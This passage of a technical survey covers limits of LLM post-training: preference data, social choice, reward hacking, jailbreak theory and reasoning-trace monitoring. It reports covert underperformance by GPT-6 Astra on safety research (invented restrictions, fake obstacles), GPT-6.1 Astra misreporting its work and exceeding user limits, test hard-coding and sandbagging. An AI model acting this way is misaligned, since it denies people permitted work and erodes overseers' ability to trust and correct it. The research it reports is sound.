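The first two errors come from imperfect optimisation and from imperfect estimates of how good each move is. $D$ measures how poorly the training attempts cover what the best player would do. Without states, the attempts have to cover whole sequences of moves, and a ten-step task with two actions has 1,024 of these, whereas with states they have to cover state-action pairs, and the ten-state lock has only 20. The last term appears only in the version with states, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the chance of predicting the next state wrongly. In a 20-step task with a possible total reward of 20, an error rate of one in 100,000 adds at most 0.16 to the shortfall.

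Both guarantees are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a model without states must do badly. They also assume that each action has a definite result. The method changes the problem, so it doesn't refute Foster and colleagues. The environment tracks the board during training, and a second model predicts the board when the system is in use. The model that chooses the moves therefore has information that a model working from its history would have to reconstruct.

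The experiments also excluded chain of thought, the usual way for a model to reconstruct the board state. Yuan and Xie made the models output only the next move, because models that were allowed to reason tended to work out future boards for themselves. The weak results of the version that saw only its moves therefore don't show the limit of what an ordinary reasoning model can do. Denser feedback also closed much of the gap. When training rewarded every move according to how good it really was, the Qwen3-4B version without board states solved 55% of Futoshiki attempts, against almost none with outcome rewards, and the version with board states solved 65%. Yuan and Xie suggest that in mathematics the state could be the set of lemmas proved so far, but they tested the method only on puzzles whose state is a board.

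## What limits come from the feedback?

The coverage theorems mostly assume that the reward is correct and concern how hard it is to find high-reward answers. Suppose instead that the algorithm always finds the model its feedback favours. Any remaining failure then comes either from the feedback or from how the algorithm uses it. To tell which, we can look for two situations that call for different models but produce exactly the same feedback. No algorithm can do well in both, but if the feedback differs, a better algorithm could help.

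### What a ranking leaves out

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies comparisons between answers, the kind of data used in RLHF. It makes assumptions that favor the trainer. The judges never make a mistake, they compare as many answers as the trainer wants, and the trainer can request new comparisons during training. The paper also assumes that pre-training gives a language model a fixed set of strategies and that post-training only decides which strategy to use on which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it has to treat many different prompts the same way.

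Suppose a model has two strategies, A and B, and cannot tell 100 prompts apart. Judges prefer A's answer on 60 of them and B's on the other 40. The table shows two situations that fit these judgements, with the true value of each answer, which the judges never report.

| | 60 prompts where A wins | 40 prompts where B wins | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins are narrow | A 0.51, B 0.50 | A 0.10, B 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
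| B's wins are narrow | A 0.90, B 0.10 | A 0.50, B 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The model should use B in the first situation and A in the second, but the comparisons are identical in both. RLHF would choose A both times, because A wins more often. Choosing at random would average about 0.50 in both situations, well below the best choice. More comparisons would not help, because the trainer already knows every winner.

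Rankings would be enough if the model could recognise the 40 prompts, because it could use the winning strategy on each. The loss therefore depends on both the rankings and the model's limited ability to tell prompts apart.

The loss can grow with the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pre-trained model with $m$ strategies, and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, some way of valuing answers makes the algorithm fall short of the best reachable model by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$. For 100 strategies that is a factor of order 10, though the theorem does not fix the constant. The proof requires far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations. The result also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how much is lost on a typical task. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that no algorithm using only rankings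 can always select the most preferred model.

Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning comes close to the bad case. Their example is backtracking, in which a model rechecks or abandons a step. Backtracking makes many answers slightly longer than necessary and occasionally corrects a wrong one. Most of the backtracking they found in DeepSeek-R1's solutions served no purpose. They then took 50 questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. It chose the one without backtracking in a large majority of cases, under both sets of instructions they tried.

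The experiment makes the first row of the table plausible for mathematics. But because both answers were always correct, it covers only prompts on which backtracking loses narrowly. It doesn't show how often backtracking wins by a lot, and a human annotator might choose differently.

### Scores, ties and noisy judges

Numerical scores remove the ambiguity. In the example, a few scores from each group of prompts would show which row of the table applies. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of scores growing only as $(\log m)^2$ reduces the worst-case loss to a constant factor.

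An easier remedy is to have judges declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. A's 60 narrow wins then disappear from the first row, and B's 40 from the second. Similarly, an automatic checker that looks only at the final answer gives two correct solutions the same reward, even if one of them backtracked. This may partly explain why reasoning models came out of RLVR and not RLHF.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that human scoring takes more effort than comparing, varies more between annotators and depends on the order in which they see the examples. Scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons can also be unreliable. According to *GOPO* (2026), such a model may rank two answers correctly but give a biased estimate of the difference between them. *Beyond Binary Preferences*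 (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, which fall between comparisons and scores, and this improved results across several benchmarks.

Judges who make mistakes can reveal more than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, they choose the better answer more often when the gap in quality is larger. If many judges compare the same two answers, the share of votes shows the size of that gap.

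Zhao and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem for RLHF, because developers can't check that real mistakes follow the rule. They also prove that a small change to the rule brings the problem back. Suppose people choose each answer with probability proportional to its value. They will prefer an answer worth 0.9 to one worth 0.1 in 90% of cases, and an answer worth 0.009 to one worth 0.001 just as often. The votes depend only on the ratio of the values, so they don't show which prompts matter. Under this rule the worst-case loss is of order $m$.

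### Judges who disagree

In the example, each of the 100 prompts counts as one vote for A or B. The same kind of loss appears when judges have different values, except that the votes come from people.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a group's average satisfaction can fall below the best possible. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and makes choices by the Bradley–Terry rule, with those values multiplied by a number $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, then for every method there are groups for which the best average is higher than the one the method achieves by a factor of at least

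$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. No algorithm can avoid this, because one comparison per person contains too little information.

The rest of the loss depends on the algorithm. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model toward a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in direct comparisons, and its worst case matches the minimum. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice the minimum even without a KL limit, and with one it can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

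Disagreement can also make a group's preferences inconsistent. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot score A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such cycles are the only preferences a reward model cannot represent. Under a standard model of random rankings with at least three judges, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows.

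The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule for three or more options meets a short list of reasonable requirements. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied the theorem to RLHF, and Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, adapted it to rules that see only a random sample of people's opinions, as a reward model does. Qiu has three requirements:

- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule should not reverse them.
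- The order of two outcomes should depend only on people's preferences between those two.
- Unless people are evenly split between two outcomes, the rule should settle on one order as the sample grows.

No rule meets all three conditions when there are three or more outcomes and the rule may return any ranking. Arrow also had to rule out dictators, but a rule that treats people as interchangeable can't have one. Another theorem covers cases where only some combinations of rankings are possible. When each issue has only two outcomes, a majority vote over a large enough sample comes close to the best possible agreement with the population.

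RLHF does not meet the second requirement. With a flexible enough reward model, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a judge ranks it above another answer. Suppose three judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. If the developer adds C, which the first three judges rank last and the other two rank between B and A, then A gets 6 points and B gets 7. B now wins, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. The outcome of RLHF therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer shows the judges. Arrow-style theorems prove that every rule has some flaw of this kind, but they don't measure how much harm it does.

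### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda count at least never reverses a preference that everyone shares. Real reward models can reverse such a preference, because they compute scores from features of the text and so can't set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features.

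Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply the result to written principles in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In Constitutional AI, for example, a list of principles guides the comparisons, and one can treat each principle as a voter. An answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward.

They explain the cause with an example that needs only one judge. Suppose each answer has two features, and the judge gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The judge values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers the third to the second. Suppose we then fit a linear reward to the judge's three comparisons by the Bradley–Terry rule, keeping the length of the weight vector at 1. The best weights are about (1.00, 0.06), which give rewards of 1.00, 0 and −0.09, so the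 third answer now ranks below the second. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature.

When several judges disagree, the fit keeps the weights small even if nobody imposes a limit on them. Large weights make the reward very confident, and a confident reward is badly wrong about some of the judges. As a result, a small difference that all the judges agree on can be outweighed by large differences that they dispute.

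More flexible rewards don't solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy construct reversals for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width. These cases use specially arranged answers and fixed features, but training a large reward model usually changes the features too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

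The comparisons here do contain the unanimous preference, so the feedback is not the cause of the failure. Ge and colleagues give a different rule that always respects unanimous preferences, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that produces fewer reversals than the usual fit. Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that ordinary training of a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Developers could get closer to these conditions by reweighting their data.

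### The most reward that training can gain

Once a developer has a reward, right or wrong, Monteiro Paes and colleagues can calculate how much of it training under a KL penalty can obtain. Their theorem, which the first section used to check a worked example, follows from the same rearrangement of the exact solution that DPO uses:

$$r = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \lambda \log Z.$$

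Averaged over the new model's answers, the right-hand side is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\log Z$. Averaged over the old model's answers, it is $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*) + \lambda\log Z$. The gain is the difference:

$$\text{gain} = \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Earlier work gave only an upper bound, which was proportional to the square root of a single KL divergence and required an assumption about how rewards are distributed.

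This formula requires the optimal model, which nobody has before training. An equivalent form uses only the base model:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

The fraction is the factor by which optimal training multiplies an answer's probability. For a base model that is right 10% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 2.32 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. The covariance is $0.1 \times 2.32 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.132$, the same gain as in the first section.

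A developer can therefore sample answers from the base model, score them, and predict the best possible gain before training. In the experiments, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough. More were needed when the penalty was light, because the gain then comes mostly from rare, high-scoring answers that a small sample can miss.

The team compared best-of-$N$ sampling, GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient method behind InstructGPT, with this limit. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful requests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-$N$ was on or near the limit at every KL distance, with $N$ up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even though the team tried many settings and reported the best run.

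All three methods used the same reward model, so PPO and GRPO fell short because of the optimiser. Best-of-$N$ avoids this shortfall but takes a lot of compute, since it generates $N$ answers for every one it delivers. The test also compared the methods at equal KL distance, which matters less to developers who hardly penalise that distance. The reward model scored the answers, so the test doesn't measure whether people would have liked them.

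### When the reward is only a proxy

If the reward is wrong, a better optimiser can make the result worse. Suppose that 10% of a base model's answers are good, 89.9% are bad, and the other 0.1% are bad answers that fool the reward model. The true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The reward model agrees except on the answers that fool it, to which it gives 2. The exact solution gives these results:

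| λ | Good answers after training on the true reward | Good answers after training on the faulty reward | Answers that fool the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 44% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 58% | 32% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

At first, a lighter penalty helps almost as much as it would with the true reward. Then bad answers begin to dominate, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the model is far worse than before training, even though its average score from the reward model has risen from 0.10 to almost 2. This is reward hacking, and it occurs here with perfect optimisation.

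Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general formula for the loss. It depends on $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, where the error is the reward model's score minus the true reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Halving the penalty squares this factor. For an error of 2, the factor rises from 55 at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 2,981 at $\lambda = 0.25$.

Whether a KL penalty is enough protection depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, a model can earn unlimited reward under the penalty and be no more useful than the base model. They also prove that relaxing the penalty can lead to real improvement if errors are light-tailed. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because small errors can also do great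 damage if they all fall on bad answers, as in the table, where no error exceeds 2.

A more general theorem concerns whether any proxy is safe to optimise. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues: if a model can vary its behaviour continuously, the only unhackable proxies are trivial or rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. If the model has only a finite set of behaviours, other unhackable proxies nearly always exist. The theorem proves only that a harmful change exists. Training may never make that change, and the coverage limits apply here too, since a run cannot reinforce an exploit it never samples.

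Averaging several reward models is one defence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound. In the example, if only one of ten reward models is fooled, the answers that fool it get an average score of 0.2, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ more than 99.9% of answers are good. If the same answers fool all ten models, averaging changes nothing. Reward models that learn from the same judges are likely to share some errors, which the theorem does not cover.

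Automatic checkers don't depend on anyone's approval, but they can be proxies too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that passed a program's tests by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of writing code that worked in general. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found reward hacking in simple simulated environments, and interprets it as a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models.

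### What has changed since 2023

Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems of RLHF when it was the main method of post-training language models. They classed 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental, meaning that RLHF alone could not fully solve them, though they acknowledged that the boundary was not sharp. The tractable problems included finding representative judges, the judges' careless mistakes, and the loss of variety in a model's answers. The fundamental ones included comparisons that don't show how strongly people prefer an answer, the use of a single reward for people who disagree, reward hacking, and people's inability to judge difficult work.

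Theorists have since quantified several of these limits. Casper and colleagues illustrated the first limit with two actions, one always worth 1 and the other worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The second action is worth four times as much on average but loses most comparisons. Zhao and colleagues proved a corresponding lower bound for every algorithm. Gölz and colleagues proved one for disagreement and also showed that RLHF loses more than it has to, so part of a problem once classed as fundamental has a technical fix.

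RLVR has had the largest practical effect. It removes human judgement from tasks that a program can check. This agrees with the 2023 classification, because RLVR avoids the difficulty of judging by replacing RLHF. Other tasks are still difficult to judge. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human judgement as a channel with limited capacity and derives a minimum error that more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

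AI-assisted judging is the main attempt to get more information from feedback. A judge model can read more than a person, and if it marks each item on a checklist separately, it returns a score and not just a winner. But it may have the same biases as people, as Gemini's preference for direct answers suggests, and a model under training can learn to exploit it like any other proxy. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased on only some prompts and shows that a trainer who can identify those prompts can correct the problem by concentrating comparisons on them.

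Better judging would not solve every problem on the 2023 list. A model may behave badly in new situations even if every reward it received in training was correct, and Casper and colleagues also classed this risk as fundamental. If two goals earn the same reward on all the training prompts, the model may learn either one.

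## Can post-training guarantee that a behaviour will not occur?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, recall a game-playing program that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. It was rewarded for collecting a coin that, in training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. No one could have detected this from its training scores, because the two goals lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

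A guarantee must therefore cover situations outside training, and it requires the behaviour to be absent, not just rare. Suppose training cuts a model's rate of harmful answers from one in ten to one in 100,000. If the model answers a billion questions a day, it still gives 10,000 harmful answers a day. The average rate also doesn't show where these failures happen. The model might fail at random, or it might fail every time in one situation out of 100,000, in which case anyone who finds that situation can repeat the failure at will.

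In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tried to train models to stop secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming in tests. They managed to "significantly reduce, but not eliminate" this behaviour, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*. A theorem from 2023 gives a reason to worry about the behaviour that remains.

### The odds of an unwanted component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

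$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before the model is given any context. The idea is that the model learns to imitate both the polite and the toxic sources in its pre-training text. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and sentences from $P_-$ have a negative average score. In this picture, post-training reduces $\alpha$.

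Context changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. After some text $s$,

$$\text{odds of } P_- \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and the text is a million times more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, the odds are about even, so the model continues like its ill-behaved component roughly half the time.

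The theorem assumes that the two components are distinguishable. For text that comes from $P_-$, each further sentence must raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average. After $n$ sentences the odds have grown by a factor of about $e^{\beta n}$, so they are even once $n$ reaches roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$:

| Weight α of the ill-behaved component | Sentences needed, β = 0.5 | Sentences needed, β = 2 |
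|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 2 |
| one in a million | 28 | 7 |
| one in a trillion | 55 | 14 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Reducing the component's share from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the length. Wolf and colleagues conclude that for any $\alpha$ above zero, some context brings the model's average behaviour arbitrarily close to that of $P_-$. The theorem still applies after training that makes the component rarer, unless the training removes it completely.

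Two common precautions don't change the conclusion. A protective instruction at the start of every conversation lowers the odds of the behaviour by some factor, but a longer context makes up for it if we also assume a limit on how much the log-odds can vary from one sentence to the next. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one works only if at least one is good. If context has made 99% of the answers bad, a batch of 16 contains a good one only 15% of the time, and if 99.99% are bad, only 0.16% of the time. The result doesn't cover a filter that can withhold every answer, because such a filter doesn't have to choose one.

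In one respect, RLHF might even make it easier to prompt a model into misbehaving. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour more distinguishable, which means a higher $\beta$. In the table, a model that went from $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 0.5 to $\alpha$ = one in a million and $\beta$ = 2 would misbehave far less often without context, but the context needed to make it misbehave would shrink from 9 sentences to 7. In the experiments, the models' output also moved towards that of the ill-behaved component as the context grew, as the theory predicts.

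### How much the mixture assumes

Even combined with the fact that a softmax model gives every text some probability, this theorem does not imply that every language model can be made to do anything. The theorem needs an ill-behaved component with a fixed weight that stays bad for as long as the text goes on, and a model can give bad behaviour a positive probability without having such a component. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before. No context makes its bad behaviour more likely. A component that wrote only bad sentences could have a weight of at most $0.01^n$, since that is how often the model writes $n$ bad sentences in a row, and this bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

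Real models, unlike that imaginary one, respond strongly to context, but they may not respond in the way the mixture implies. In a chat, the user writes much of the text. If a model has learned to treat the user's messages as evidence about the user and not about itself, both components will give those messages the same probability, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the odds don't change. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of their result for conversations, but it assumes that the components remain distinguishable in that setting. Whether a training method can break that assumption is an empirical question.

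Context windows are also finite, so if $\alpha$ were small enough, the required text would not fit. With $\beta$ = 1 and room for 1,000 sentences, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $e^{-1000}$ for the argument to fail, and it is hard to imagine anyone verifying that.

Wolf and colleagues present the "jailbreaks" that users found for ChatGPT as a large-scale demonstration of the theorem. The jailbreaks do show that a model with a low average rate of bad behaviour can still be made to misbehave. They are weaker evidence for the mixture, since a model could also fail in unusual contexts because training never covered them.

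### Drift in the written reasoning

If a behaviour may survive training, developers can at least watch for it, for example by having a monitor read a reasoning model's working for signs of trouble. This only helps if the working remains readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether training keeps it so, and they measure a model's language drift as

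$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for the prompt $x$. Drift is high when the model gives very little probability to things that people would write.

The paper's first theorem is that RLVR puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language. Two models with the same success rate get the same outcome reward, even if one reasons in plain English and the other in a private code. Reward can therefore keep rising during a run while the reasoning drifts.

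Sullivan and Koller's second theorem gives a finite limit on drift in supervised fine-tuning, because the loss covers the reasoning as well. Giving almost no probability to a text in the training distribution would raise the model's loss, and Sullivan and Koller define a supervised run as one in which the loss never rises. The theorem assumes that every possible text has some probability in that distribution. Very rare texts add very little to the loss, so the limit can be enormous and is a poor guide to how far an actual run will drift. Sullivan and Koller accept that a given supervised run may drift further than a given RLVR run on the same task.

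The first theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. In the exact solution for penalised training, the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ depends only on the answer, so different chains of reasoning that lead to the same answer keep their relative probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the solution adds at most $1/\lambda$ to the starting model's drift. This bound is 1 when $\lambda = 1$ but 1,000 when $\lambda = 0.001$, so it is very weak for the light penalties used in recent reasoning runs.

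The third theorem says that a cap on drift is also a cap on reward. Whatever the cap, a looser one allows a strictly higher best expected reward. This sounds like proof that readable reasoning costs performance, but the size of the cost is missing. Suppose people solve a kind of problem 90% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. Suppose too that the model's reasoning is exactly like theirs, and only its final answers improve:

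| Model's success rate | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

Drift grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%, because people sometimes write the wrong answer and the model no longer does. A cap of 1.06 would satisfy the theorem and lose one correct answer in a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers and that they have not established how steep the trade-off is. They reply that on problems people mostly get wrong, human-like reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote such reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words to mean something else. That argument is reasonable for very hard problems, but it doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is.

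### Where drift appears in practice

Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour, and little when RLVR only brings out what the base model can already do. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, five times each. Three other chat models then read part of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the trained model had given. The last column below is the area between the two legibility curves at similar accuracy. A negative number means RLVR left the reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did.

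| Base model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility, RLVR minus supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

A problem counts as solved before training if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models tended to keep going after answering and invent more questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, and it showed almost no drift. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became less legible. For example, one of Llama's solutions merged the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

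The pattern fits the prediction, but only one model is on the easy side, and it comes from a different family from the other two. Reasoning in ordinary English that skips steps would also score lower on the guessing test. Sullivan and Koller did not test their third theorem, but they cite DeepSeek's experience that penalising mixed languages made the reasoning more readable and the results worse.

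Llama models from separate RLVR runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than Llama models from separate supervised runs, and the same was true of Gemma. The RLVR runs had evidently diverged, so a model trained on the same data as another would not necessarily monitor it well.

### What training fixed and what it introduced

Developers can make many bad behaviours rarer, and AI agents can now do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in multi-turn audits, and on models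 up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, each given one attempt and up to eight hours, devised less effective methods. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

Anthropic reports these results as how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closes. If a model behaves honestly in 80% of tests before training and 95% afterwards, the method has closed three quarters of the gap, but the model is still dishonest in one test out of 20. The agents also worked on failures that somebody had already defined and built a test for, as the paper's title indicates.

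OpenAI rewarded good traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, in realistic situations and then looked for effects elsewhere. Scores improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. This suggests that good behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks, although scores on the other nine benchmarks did not improve.

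In August 2026, OpenAI staff found that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was adding needless preliminaries to safety research, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. No benchmark had been tracking this failure. One researcher's project stalled for days until they switched to another model. The fullest account of the investigation is IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study that OpenAI published in November.

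OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

Open refusals explain only a little of the 6-point gap. It shrank to 5 points when OpenAI excluded attempts in which Astra refused, and to 4.7 when it also excluded those in which the written reasoning showed an intention to hold back. It fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI excluded every attempt with even a passing ethical doubt in the reasoning. Doubt and poor work went together, but excluding attempts after the fact can't show that one caused the other. When OpenAI told the model to be careful, the gap grew by half,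 which thezvi also reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

The gap grew from near zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning. Investigators found one grader that, in certain tests, scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full help. They also found a supervised data set that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting that data set's effect from the finished model's parameters closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the data set alone had caused the problem. The company had complete access to the model, its data and its training history, and could measure the behaviour, but it still could not identify the exact cause. This makes it hard to promise that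 the next training run will not produce something similar.

The next version got worse in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at describing what it had done and at staying within the limits users set. Testing worked in this case, because OpenAI measured the regression before any public release.

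In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment in October. It questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also records this verdict. METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. A low rating on those grounds would not carry over to a more capable model with the same post-training.

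### Predicting which traits training strengthens

The Astra investigation began after the behaviour had caused trouble. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method meant to explain such changes during training. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the pressure behind a bad trait and remove it. The team reports checking the method on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

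A closely related calculation comes from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average level into an effect of selection and an effect of transmission:

$$\Delta\bar t = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,t)}{\bar w} + \text{transmission}.$$

Here $t$ is the level of the trait in an answer and $w$ is the weight that training gives to the answer. Suppose half of a model's answers sound overconfident, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. If training keeps only the right answers, the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5, so the overconfident share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The trait spreads because overconfident answers are more often right, even though the reward does not depend on tone.

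*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model's internal features during 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. It kept the definition of each feature fixed so that only selection could change the average. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether the feature would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much, because the correlation can change during training.

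Selection can also make a rare trait common quickly. Suppose a trait appears in one answer in a million, and answers with it succeed 1.5 times as often as the rest. Each round of selection multiplies the trait's odds by 1.5, so after 34 rounds nearly half of all answers have it. A test of a few thousand answers before training would almost certainly have missed it.

These methods require someone to name a trait and be able to detect it before computing its covariance with reward. Covariance also can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour in training, such as seeking the coin and running right. Redwood Research argues in its behavioural selection model that a model's prior leanings also affect which motive it ends up with, and those are harder to measure.

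### What a clean test supports

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. The usual 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so the true rate is probably below 0.03%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. The bound does not apply when someone searches for a situation in which the model fails, which is the case that Wolf and colleagues' theorem addresses.

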